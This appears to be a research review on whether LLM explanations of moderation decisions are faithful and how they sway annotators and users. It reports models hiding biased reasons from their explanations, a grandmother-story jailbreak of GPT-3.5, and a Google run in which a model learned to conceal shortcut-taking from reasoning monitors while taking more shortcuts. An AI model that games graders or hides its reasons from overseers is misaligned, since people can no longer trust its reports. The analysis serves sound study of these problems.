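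The advantage in overall accuracy looks solid, but the advantage in correcting errors is less certain. Each group had only 20 people, with four wrong answers per person, so 47.5% is 38 corrections out of 80, compared with 29 for the experts' explanations. The paper also reports the same test statistic (H = 22.30) for both accuracy and error correction. Two different measures would hardly ever produce the same value, so one is probably a copying mistake.

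An explanation of a wrong answer to an LSAT question can help readers reject that answer, because everything they need to check it is printed in the question. If GPT-5 wrongly writes that the passage rules out an option, a reader can look at the passage and see the mistake. When Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles instead, people who read a model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest share of any group, though the differences between groups weren't significant. Describing a pattern of shapes in words probably doesn't make it much easier to check.

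As with the LSAT questions, readers can check the explanations of many moderation decisions against the text. If an explanation says a post attacks "everyone over seventy", a reader can check the post in a few seconds. But deciding whether to remove a sweeping remark about older drivers is less clear-cut than answering an LSAT question, which has one correct answer that follows from the text. Even on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of GPT-5's errors.

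### When annotators label with a model's help

Annotators who use a model's suggestions, by contrast, may have no correct answers to compare theirs with, and their labels are then treated as correct. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggested tags for conversation excerpts chose far more of those tags than workers who didn't. Seeing the suggestions also made workers more confident, but not faster.

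The suggestions made the workers agree with each other much more. Without suggestions, all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's tags. When the interface highlighted those tags in advance, this rose to 38%. Researchers usually take agreement among annotators as a sign that labels are reliable, but some of this agreement came from everyone seeing the same suggestions.

This can happen even if the model is no better than an annotator. Suppose any two annotators agree on 67% of posts, and a model's labels match each annotator's own judgment equally often. Now each annotator accepts the model's label without thinking on a random half of the posts. On a quarter of posts, both accept it and agree for certain. On the other three quarters, they agree 67% of the time, as before. Overall agreement rises to

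0.25 + 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.75

although nobody has judged a single post more carefully.

GPT-4 also looks better when its tags are judged against those of workers who saw its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's tags with the workers' majority choices using F1, which is 1 when two sets of tags match perfectly. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against tags from workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against tags from workers who had seen them. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. "Basing decisions on data" appeared as a reason for vaccine decisions in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

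Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast on average with the suggestions, though one expert went from 87 words a minute to 330 and another only from 110 to 130. These figures are rough because the study had only four experts and four transcripts, but all four experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they saw its suggestions.

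Suggestions can also affect what people leave out. At an earlier stage, the same experts drew up the list of topics. The two who worked without GPT-4 produced 27 between them, and the two who started from its list produced 12, mostly by merging or deleting its topics. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping. A moderator who starts from a model's list of what is wrong with a post could overlook a problem in the same way.

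These two studies used suggestions without written reasons, but *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) included explanations. Twenty people wrote instructions for GPT-4o to label the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19, looked at its labels, and revised their instructions at least four times. Eight of them also read GPT-4o's explanations. At the end, the participants labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers measured how well GPT-4o's labels matched theirs.

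The eight people who had read explanations agreed more with each other in their labels than the 12 who hadn't (a kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.19). But only two of the eight improved GPT-4o's accuracy over the session, compared with seven of the 12. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations led users to adapt to the model instead of adapting the model to themselves.

The difference in improvement is weak evidence on its own, because chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in six. The groups also weren't fully random, because two people assigned explanations went mostly or entirely without them and were counted in the other group.

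GPT-4o's accuracy with people's very first instructions may be a better sign of influence. It was higher in the group that read explanations (59%, compared with 51%). He and colleagues treat this difference as a coincidence, noting that people wrote those instructions before reading any explanations. But the researchers measured accuracy against labels that people wrote at the end, after at least four rounds of looking at GPT-4o's labels and explanations. If the explanations had moved people towards GPT-4o's way of labelling, its first attempt would look more accurate when compared with their final labels.

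None of these studies asked annotators to write their own reasons after seeing a model's, so we can only infer how much the model's would influence theirs. Suppose annotators read a model's explanation that the pensioner post "treats one slow driver as proof that everyone over seventty is unfit to drive", and then write why the post breaks the rule. Several of them will probably write something about generalising from one driver. A researcher who compares the model's explanations with these "human" ones will find that they match well, and may conclude that the model reasons like people do. Older datasets such as HateXplain avoid this problem because their annotators worked before language models were in common use. For newer datasets, it would help to have some annotators write their reasons without seeing the model's, and to record which explanations each annotator saw.

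### Why people follow a wrong answer

There are four likely reasons why explanations of wrong decisions still persuade people: the text is fluent, it adds details that sound like evidence, checking it takes effort, and people stick close to the first answer they see (anchoring). The experiments can separate some of these reasons but not others.

Fluency and detail can't fully account for the persuasion, because suggestions without reasons also have large effects. Schroeder and colleagues' tags were only a few words long, and in Danry and colleagues' experiment, the label alone had a larger effect than adding an explanation did.

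Choi and colleagues attribute the effect of such suggestions to anchoring, as researchers often do, but their design shows only that the suggestions changed the experts' answers, not how. The experts may have anchored on the suggestions, been reminded of topics they would have missed, or assumed that GPT-4 knew better. Danry and colleagues had people give their own rating before seeing the AI's, and many still changed it. That looks more like taking advice than anchoring, because the first answer they had in mind was their own.

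Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation more directly in a small study with 27 people and the visual puzzles. People answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% after the model's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the model's answer but rose after the explanation. In this study, the explanation mainly made people surer of an answer they had already settled on. Some of the explanations were heatmaps instead of text, so this result isn't only about written explanations.

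The effort of checking would explain why GPT-5's explanations helped on the LSAT questions while the explanations of visual puzzles didn't. For short texts, He and colleagues argue that reading the text and deciding usually takes less effort than also checking an explanation. Most social media posts are short, so this could apply to moderation. But easy access to the evidence doesn't always stop a wrong explanation from misleading people. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had the Wikipedia passages next to a wrong explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. The people with explanations spent slightly longer on each claim, so they hadn't skipped the reading.

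The effects of fluency and added detail are the hardest to separate because a model's explanation nearly always has both. Marusich and colleagues came closest by varying how persuasive the explanations were while keeping their length and reading level similar. More persuasive wording didn't make people follow the model more, which suggests that tone matters less than having an explanation at all. But even the neutral explanations were fluent. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give people the same reasons for a wrong decision in both clumsy and polished prose, along with a polished text that contains no reasons.

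## Does a convincing explanation show how the model decided?

A convincing explanation doesn't show how the model decided, because a model can write one without reporting what caused its decision. It writes explanations, like all its text, by predicting which words should come next. Once the verdict is in the text, the model can produce an explanation by predicting words that fit that verdict.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example based on a test by Miles Turpin and colleagues. A model is asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with (A) for implausible and (B) for plausible. It picks (B) and explains that throw-ins are common in football. When the options are swapped, it picks (B) again, which now means implausible, and explains that throws are usually a job for goalkeepers or defenders. Neither explanation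 mentions the order of the options, which seems to have determined the model's answers.

*Explain the Flag* similarly reports that when its hate speech detection system misclassified a text, the explanation tended to include extra information supporting the verdict, some of it irrelevant.

Researchers disagree about whether a model could do better. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that it has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, are less categorical. The same network writes the verdict and the explanation, so in principle it could draw on or simulate whatever led to the verdict. They add that a model could also get its reasons right with no self-knowledge at all, if it imitates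 people closely enough in both tasks. So researchers have to test explanations to find out. (A system that decides by counting votes and fills in its explanation from the log avoids the problem, at least for the count.)

### What training rewards

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the pressure to make explanations plausible may make them less faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model learns from trillions of tokens of human writing, so the reasons it gives resemble the reasons people give. Developers then have people rate its answers, and train it to write answers that score well. The raters don't know what caused an answer, so they can reward an explanation for being coherent but not for being faithful. Researchers also mostly evaluate plausibility, and they have no agreed measure of faithfulness that would show whether it had declined.

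This argument shows that training doesn't reward faithfulness, but not that training reduces it. Raters' preferences do no harm when the real cause of a decision is also a reason that people accept. They conflict with faithfulness when the real cause looks bad. For example, the model that left the pensioner post up did so only because the post contained no slur. A rater choosing between "no listed slur" and a thoughtful paragraph about road policy will probably choose the paragraph. Training on that choice teaches the model to write such paragraphs, but the model can still decide by checking for slurs. Agarwal and colleagues write only that this kind of training "could potentially be at odds" with faithful explanations, and they ran no experiment to check.

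Agarwal and colleagues give an example that is close to moderation. GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to make napalm, and listed "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. When the same request appeared in a sentimental story about a dead grandmother, it complied. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the word "napalm" didn't really cause the refusal. The example doesn't establish this, because the word may have caused the first refusal and the story may have overridden it, much as a moderator might remove a slur in an insult but leave it in a quotation. The example does show that the explanation was incomplete, since anyone who relied on it would have expected a second refusal.

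Agarwal and colleagues suggest teaching models with examples of faithful explanations. But Madsen and colleagues point out that somebody would first need to know the true explanations, and people don't know them either. Examples written by people would probably teach a model to sound even more like a person.

### Deleting the cited words

Highlighted words are the easiest explanations to test, because a researcher can delete them. DeYoung and colleagues pair their comprehensiveness score, the fall in the model's confidence without the cited words, with a sufficiency score, which measures how far confidence falls when the model sees nothing else:

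sufficiency = confidence(full post) − confidence(cited words alone)

In the earlier example, deleting the second sentence of the pensioner post cut the model's confidence from 90% to 35%, so the comprehensiveness score was 0.55. If the model's confidence with only that sentence is 84%, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Both scores suggest that the highlight is faithful, since a faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. If the model had cited "Stuck behind" instead, the scores might be 0.01 and 0.80, which would indicate that the highlight was unfaithful.

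If both scores are low, the cited words were enough to produce the verdict, but so was something else in the post. The text that uses "great" twice would score this way.

Both scores need the model's confidence as a number, which companies often don't reveal for their chatbots. Madsen and colleagues designed a test that needs only the model's answers. They had a model classify a text and then explain itself in one of three ways:

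- by editing the text so that the model would give the opposite answer
- by listing the important words, which the researchers then blacked out
- by blacking out the important words itself.

The researchers then gave the altered text to the same model in a new session. An edit passed if the model's answer flipped, and a list or redaction passed if the model answered "unknown". The new session matters because, within the same conversation, the model might flip its answer only because the user had just asked it to.

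In their illustration, Llama 2 rejects a biology graduate for a senior software job. When they ask for a résumé edit of at most five words that would reverse the decision, the model replaces the biology degree with one in computer science. It accepts the edited résumé in a new session, so the explanation passes the test.

The results are dated, since the models were Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best with edits, Mistral with word lists, and the larger Falcon with redactions. The largest Llama 2 model's edits worked consistently only on the reviews, while its word lists worked only on two of the other three tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference to that model, so its failures don't seem to come from the phrasing. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general, including ordinary free-text ones, which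 this test can't check. They didn't test ChatGPT or GPT-4, partly because they feared the licence terms could make them financially liable for an unflattering result.

Passing the test shows only that an edit would change the verdict, and many edits would. A model could flip its verdict on the pensioner post by replacing the whole post with a recipe. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also scores how close each edit stays to the original and how much it overlaps with the words that human annotators highlighted. The overlap measures plausibility, so a model can score well on it even if its edits aren't faithful.

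### Changing only the group

A free-text explanation often cites no particular words, so a researcher may have nothing to delete. But they can change something in the input the explanation doesn't mention and see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose someone on the town forum writes, "The Muslims next door let their dog bark all night. Typical." A model removes the post and explains that "Typical" turns a complaint about noise into a generalisation. A researcher then changes only "Muslims" to "Baptists", and the model lets the post stand. Both versions contain "Typical", so the decisions differed because of the group named, which the model's explanation didn't mention.

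A single changed decision could be due to chance, so the researcher should run each version many times. The group might also be a defensible reason for the decision, for example if the forum holds that generalisations do more harm to people who already get a lot of abuse. A faithful explanation would then have to include that reason.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests models' decisions with swaps like this, such as changing "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington". It also swaps signs of prestige. In one case, a model changed its advice on a share from "buy" to "hold" when the same figures came from a small investor's blog instead of a JP Morgan analyst.

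*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) measures faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the answer. The method identifies the actual influences by having a second model rewrite the question with one concept changed, then using a statistical model to estimate how much each concept affects the answer. On a social bias task, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and on medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

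*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that changed newer models' hiring, loan and university admissions decisions but didn't appear in their written reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most transparent model overall, and its reasoning often included demographic factors that other models left out. But its reasoning omitted some biases in hiring, all of which concerned race. This is consistent with models leaving out the reasons that look worst, though one model's results can't establish that.

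None of these studies tested moderation decisions. Moderation may be a harder case because, under a rule about race or religion, the group is a legitimate part of the reason for a decision. An explanation can therefore name the group without revealing that the model would have decided differently for another group.

### Using an explanation to predict the model

A more favourable result comes from asking whether explanations help anyone predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models play the predictor. The predictor sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question, and guesses how the first model will answer the altered one. It does this with and without the first model's explanation, and the difference is the simulatability gain:

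simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

If predictors correctly guess the model's decision on 70 of 100 altered posts without explanations and on 78 with them, the gain is 0.08. Subtracting the score without explanations matters because predictors can often guess what a model will do from general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped.

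*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found the same with human participants as well as models. Predictors tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, but explanations made them less likely to do so. Explanations also made the human participants more confident.

Agarwal and colleagues describe earlier work by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) as finding that people who relied on models' explanations often predicted the models' behaviour wrongly. That finding and the results above can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. If explanations raise accuracy from 50% to 58%, they help, but people still guess wrong 42% of the time.

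*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* points out that the result also depends on which alterations the researchers try. If they alter the post about the dog only by removing "Typical" or changing the dog to a stereo, the explanation that cites "Typical" might predict every verdict correctly. It would fail only if they also tried changing "Muslims" to "Baptists".

### Do models stand by their own reasons?

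Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, wanted a test that doesn't need altered posts, because toxic texts are hard to alter well. Their three-stage test treats an explanation as an argument and checks whether the model stays consistent with it.

1. **Justify.** The model decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. **Uphold the reasons.** The model sees the text again with its own list, and answers whether the list is enough. One prompt asks about further information in the text, and another asks about outside knowledge.
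3. **Uphold the stance.** If the model called the text toxic, it sees its reasons one at a time and answers whether each is enough by itself. If it called the text non-toxic, it sees the list with one reason missing and answers whether it needs anything more.

The third stage treats the two verdicts differently because they have a different logic. Suppose a forum bans threats, slurs and insults to groups:

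toxic = threat **or** slur **or** insult to a group

not toxic = no threat **and** no slur **and** no insult to a group

One violation is enough for removal, so a moderator who finds a threat can stop reading. To clear a post, the moderator has to rule out all three kinds of violation. If the explanation for clearing a post doesn't say that it contains no slurs, the post might still contain one.

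Mothilal and colleagues calculate six scores between 0 and 1. Most use the model's confidence, which is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, with more weight on the words that carry the meaning.

| Score | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | How confident the reasons are and how closely they relate to the text | High |
| Diversity in support | How much the reasons differ from one another, weighted by confidence | High |
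| Unused internal information | How confident and how new any extra reasons from the text are | Low |
| Unused external information | The same for extra reasons from outside knowledge | Low |
| Reason sufficiency | Whether the model accepts each single reason for "toxic" as enough | High |
| Reason necessity | Whether the model notices that a reason for "not toxic" is missing | High |

For instance, strength of support is the average, over all the reasons, of

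0.8 × confidence + 0.2 × similarity to the text

and the sufficiency of a single reason is

weight × confidence in the answer × (1 − informativeness of any new reasons)

The weight is 1 if the model answers that the reason is enough, 0.5 if its answer expresses doubt, and 0.1 if it answers that the reason is not enough.

The researchers tested three Llama models and one Ministral model on five sets of toxic and harmless texts: CivilComments, HateXplain, RealToxicityPrompts, ImplicitToxicity and ToxiGen. These are the average scores for HateXplain.

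| | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Diversity in support | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Unused internal information | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Unused external information | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Reason sufficiency | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Reason necessity | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

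Results were similar on the other four datasets. The models gave reasonable first explanations, and the largest model gave the best ones, but the models' later responses were mostly inconsistent with those explanations.

Some of the scores are misleading unless they are read alongside the models' answers. Llama 70B was the most consistent model in the second stage, upholding its own list of reasons for more than 90% of texts. Its scores, including the worst one for unused information, come from the few texts where it added something. Llama 8B judged its list to be enough for about 40–60% of texts, yet added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral has the best score for necessity mainly because it nearly always judged that more reasons were needed, whatever the verdict. It accepted its own list only three times across all five datasets.

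The scores for sufficiency depend heavily on the weights. A model that answers "not enough" can't score above 0.1, so the 0.04 for Llama 3B and Ministral mainly reflects how rarely they accepted a single reason as enough. They also often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question. Llama 8B accepted single reasons, with an average score of 0.606 for its answers, but then added new reasons with an average informativeness of 0.425. Multiplying the averages gives 0.606 × (1 − 0.425) ≈ 0.35, close to its actual average of 0.36. It therefore lost about two-fifths of its score by adding reasons after answering that one was enough.

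But rejecting a single reason is a mistake only if every reason on the list is a violation by itself. For the pensioner post, a model might list "it is about people over seventy" and "it generalises from one driver". Neither is a violation by itself, because a post can mention people over seventy politely, and a generalisation about BMW drivers breaks no rule. A model that correctly rejected each reason would score at most 0.1.

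Another possible cause, according to Mothilal and colleagues, is that chatbots learn to be helpful, so they tend to add something when asked whether there is anything to add. The test therefore measures both how well a model follows instructions and how well it reasons. The researchers also had no independent way to check that high scores mean good reasoning.

An explanation can get a perfect consistency score without being faithful. The model that removed the post about the Muslim neighbours could give "Typical" as sufficient reason every time, with full confidence, and its explanation would still leave out the group. Another model might give the real cause of its decision but answer inconsistently when asked again. Mothilal and colleagues treat consistency as separate from faithfulness, and none of their six scores tests whether changing the post changes the verdict.

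### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues think most existing faithfulness tests don't show how the model decided. Most of these tests alter a text and treat a changed verdict as evidence that the altered part mattered to the decision, and the paper lists several ways this can go wrong.

A model can give different answers to the same text on different runs, but researchers can account for this by running each version of the text many times.

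A change as small as a missing comma can also flip a model's verdict, so researchers need a baseline. Suppose changing the group flips the verdict on 30 posts out of 100, while changing a comma or a neutral word flips 8. Then about 22 of the flips probably have something to do with the group.

A model may also ignore the text and answer from general knowledge. Some models still report a sentiment after researchers have deleted every word that expresses one. Herrewijnen and colleagues count this against the deletion tests, but concede that it could show that the explanation is unfaithful. The second interpretation is better, because if a model would have reached the same verdict without the words it cites, those words probably weren't the reason, unless other words in the post gave the same reason.

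Unnatural or machine-written text is a harder problem. A model may refuse to classify a mangled post, and it may respond to hidden patterns in machine-written text. This is a fair objection to having a model write its own edited versions, as Madsen and colleagues did, but it matters less when a person changes one word.

These objections are good reasons to add controls, and the paper mostly recommends that researchers account for them. Its point that asking a model to explain itself can change its decision deserves more attention from platforms. If a platform's model normally decides without explaining, and explains only when asked later, researchers have to test that arrangement rather than a model that does both at once.

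Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate instead of accounts of how the model reasoned. But they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which would mean the tests they criticise are still needed.

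Whether that last claim is right depends on who is acting. A moderator who reads that the pensioner post makes a sweeping remark can check the post and decide, and it doesn't matter what made the model flag it. The author of the post about the dog is in a different position. If the explanation cites "Typical", the author will leave that word out next time, and the model may remove the post again because it still says "Muslims". An engineer trying to fix the model would make the same mistake. (The AI researchers who mostly wanted explanations to fit human reasoning were thinking of what makes an explanation good to read.)

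### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

In October 2026, Google published direct evidence of the kind of conflict that Agarwal and colleagues had predicted. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of scoring well without doing the task, such as tailoring an answer to the grader. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see what a model is doing.

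By the end of the run, the model mentioned its shortcuts less but still took them, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

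Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have left 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end, roughly four times as many. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than the 61% for the words, so the model probably also used fewer or blander words for the shortcuts it still mentioned. This calculation is rough because signs of shortcuts aren't quite the same as a count of them.

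In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The lesson probably carries over from reasoning that a model writes before it answers to explanations it writes afterwards for a user. Suppose a platform trained a model to write removal notices that readers rate highly or that lead to fewer appeals. If readers dislike notices that give a crude reason, the model will learn to leave that reason out, but nothing in the training will stop it from deciding that way. This kind of training might even affect explanations more than reasoning. A model uses its reasoning to work out the answer, so the reasoning has to stay at least partly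 connected to the task. An explanation written after the decision doesn't need that connection.

A platform could lower this risk by training the decision and the explanation separately, and by checking explanations with tests such as swapping the group mentioned in a post, not just with readers' ratings.

### Do people know their own reasons?

People's explanations are often unreliable records of how they decided, so all this counts less heavily against models than it otherwise would. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason, much as the model that picked (B) twice didn't. When asked, nearly all the shoppers denied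 that position had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible cause rather than by looking inward. They cited experiments in which outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same causes that participants reported. On this view, people's reports are sometimes right, but for the same reason that an outsider's guess can be right. Madsen and colleagues raise the same possibility for models that imitate people well.

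Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the situation, so they can't know what they would have done in the other. They also complained that the theory was hard to refute, because its defenders could dismiss any accurate report as a lucky guess. In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are paying attention to during a task, but are less reliable when someone asks them afterwards why they did what they did.

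Smith and Miller's reply applies to models too, since a model that has seen only the post about Muslims can't observe what it would have done with the one about Baptists. That is a good reason not to accuse the model of lying or lacking insight. But someone whose post was removed still needs to know what would have changed the decision, and they can't learn that from the explanation.

Ericsson and Simon's point is a reason to collect annotators' explanations while they are deciding. HateXplain collected its highlights after the labels, sometimes from a different worker. Highlights also can't show some causes of a decision, because they can only contain words from the post. Giorgi and colleagues found that annotators' age, religion and other traits often went along with systematic differences in what they labelled as hateful. If an annotator is quicker to see hate because of their own experience,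 the highlight will still show only words such as "They should all".

Researchers could test annotators' explanations the same way as models', by showing half the annotators the post about Muslims and the other half the one about Baptists. If the labels differ but hardly anyone gives the religious group as a reason, the annotators' explanations are unfaithful in the same way as the model's. The test would need more people, though, because an annotator who has seen one version will remember it, whereas a model can judge both in separate sessions.

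## Do people accept a removal more readily when it is explained?

People tend to call the removal of their own post fairer if they were given a reason. But nearly all the evidence comes from explanations written by people, often as fixed templates, and most of it can't separate the effect of the explanation from other differences between explained and unexplained removals.

People whose posts are removed also read explanations differently than paid raters do. Whoever wrote the pensioner post knows what it was supposed to mean, has lost the post, and may never hear from a moderator.

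### Hours after losing a post

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a removal. A program sampled new posts from random communities, checked them three hours later, and messaged users whose posts had disappeared. Only 8.2% of those contacted responded.

About 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. Of the 849 written answers, 37% expressed confusion about why the post was removed. A common complaint was "I have no idea what I did wrong." The share of confused users could be higher, because nobody asked them directly whether they understood the reason.

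The 360 people who said they had received an explanation rated the removal as fairer. The standardised coefficient was 0.384, after the researchers allowed for age, education, gender and history on Reddit. To convert it to points on the five-point fairness scale, we multiply by the standard deviation of the ratings (about 1.34) and divide by that of the yes-or-no answer about explanations (about 0.49):

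0.384 × 1.34 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1.05

Ratings were about one point higher when the removal was explained, which is a big difference. By the same calculation, people's ratings of how likely they were to post there again were only about a quarter of a point higher (a coefficient of 0.088).

Some of the one-point difference probably comes from how people found out about the removal. Reddit didn't automatically notify authors, and 379 respondents first learned from the researchers' invitation that their post had been removed. They could make up as much as 69% of the 547 people who received no explanation. Respondents who had noticed the removal beforehand tended to give higher fairness ratings, as did those who had expected it, but the researchers didn't include either factor when they estimated the effect of receiving an explanation. One respondent didn't mind the removal but wrote that "it's not ok that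 I didn't get informed". Reddit's recent test of notices without reasons could help separate the effect of being notified from the effect of receiving an explanation.

Among people who received explanations, those who learned something new from them rated the removal as fairer, but weren't significantly more likely to expect to post again. People who had read the community's rules before posting rated the removal as less fair. Someone who checked the rules and believes they followed them has more reason to object. Some also complained that the rules were subjective. An explanation that only names the rule won't help someone with these objections much.

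### Fewer removals later

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied users' behaviour rather than their opinions, using 32 million Reddit posts to link removal explanations to what users posted afterwards and whether moderators removed it. According to its abstract, as quoted in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*, explanations reduced the odds of future removals.

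*Balancing Acts*, a smaller study by Liangfei Qiu and a co-author, followed about 10,000 users in 40 Reddit communities and had similar results. According to UF Warrington College of Business, users broke fewer rules and wrote posts that got more upvotes after a removal, and both effects were stronger when moderators explained the removal.

Neither study assigned explanations at random, and communities whose moderators explain removals may also have clearer rules and more patient members. The removal itself can also change what people do. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that when Facebook's automated system deleted a comment, its author went on to break fewer rules but also posted less, which leaves moderators less to remove.

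People can also use an explanation to get around a rule. The best evidence is *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), a randomised experiment on Reddit that showed some users messages about the rules while they were writing. Removals by Automod, the keyword-based tool, fell by 34.9%, but removals by human moderators didn't change significantly. Users in the treated group who submitted a post were 17.7% more likely to have a moderator remove it. The paper suggests that some people gave up on posts that weren't allowed, while others changed a few words to get past the filter. The fall in automatic removals therefore doesn't show that everyone learned the rule.

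### 11.8 million moderation events

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million Reddit removal messages from 2021 to 2025. They compared messages from bots, from moderators' personal accounts, and from shared "modteam" accounts, which don't reveal which moderator is writing.

The researchers couldn't ask anyone how they felt, so they inferred three reactions from posting records. The first was self-censorship, which they defined as an unusually steep drop in posting. For each user, they calculated

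x = log(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1))

where the extra 1 stands for the removed post, and turned the result into a probability:

self-censorship = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443 × (x + 1.846)))

If someone posted ten times up to and including the removed post, and ten times in the same length of time afterwards, their self-censorship score is 0.07. The score is 0.16 if they post five times afterwards, and 0.66 if they post once. Someone who posted less because they were on holiday would get the same score as someone who posted less because they were afraid to.

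The second reaction, resistance, depends on how often moderators act against the user again, relative to how much the user posts. The score is close to zero for most people and rises steeply when this rate approaches one half. (The published formula has a slope of −0.2, but only the −20 given in the text produces the paper's median score of 0.000045.)

Compliance is what remains:

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

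A user who keeps posting at the same rate and has no more removals gets a compliance score of about 0.93. Nobody checked whether these users' later posts followed the rules, so "compliance" here means continuing to post without further removals.

Bots came out ahead on both measures.

| Sender, compared with bots | Self-censorship | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | +0.072 | −0.045 |
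| Modteam accounts | +0.085 | −0.078 |

The gap of 0.085 is about what we would see if one more user in 11 stopped posting and everyone else carried on as before. The differences in resistance were too small to matter much.

Zhou and colleagues call this an "impersonality advantage". In their view, users see a bot's message as routine rule enforcement but a person's message as a judgment. A modteam account might be worst because users can't tell whether they are dealing with a person, and so feel that an appeal is hopeless. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure any of these feelings.

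### Did the bots have easier cases?

Bots and people mostly removed posts for different reasons. These are the shares of each sender's messages for which the researchers identified a reason, excluding a small category of member reports.

| Reason for removal | Bots | Personal accounts | Modteam accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account issues | 62% | 17% | 19% |
| Formatting or structure | 20% | 15% | 17% |
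| Rule or scope violations | 9% | 28% | 31% |
| Content quality | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| Spam or scams | 3% | 19% | 8% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.6% | 4% | 7% |

An account issue means the account is too new, unverified, or has too little karma, Reddit's running score of votes on a user's posts. These users haven't written anything wrong and often only need to wait, so it isn't surprising that many keep posting.

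But this difference in caseload can't explain the whole gap. Average self-censorship ranged from 0.081 for formatting problems to 0.145 for harmful content. If the sender made no difference within a category, two senders could differ by at most 0.064, even if one handled only formatting and the other only harmful content. The actual gaps were larger, and Zhou and colleagues found that the sender still mattered within each category.

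But the categories are broad. "Harmful or illegal content" includes both copyright infringement and sexual content involving minors. Within a category, bots probably handle the cases that a keyword can catch, leaving people those that need judgment and are more likely to start an argument.

The users may differ too. People with new accounts are often just starting to use Reddit, so their posting may be rising anyway. An established user who gets a message from a human moderator may have been unusually active that month, in which case their posting would probably have fallen even without the removal.

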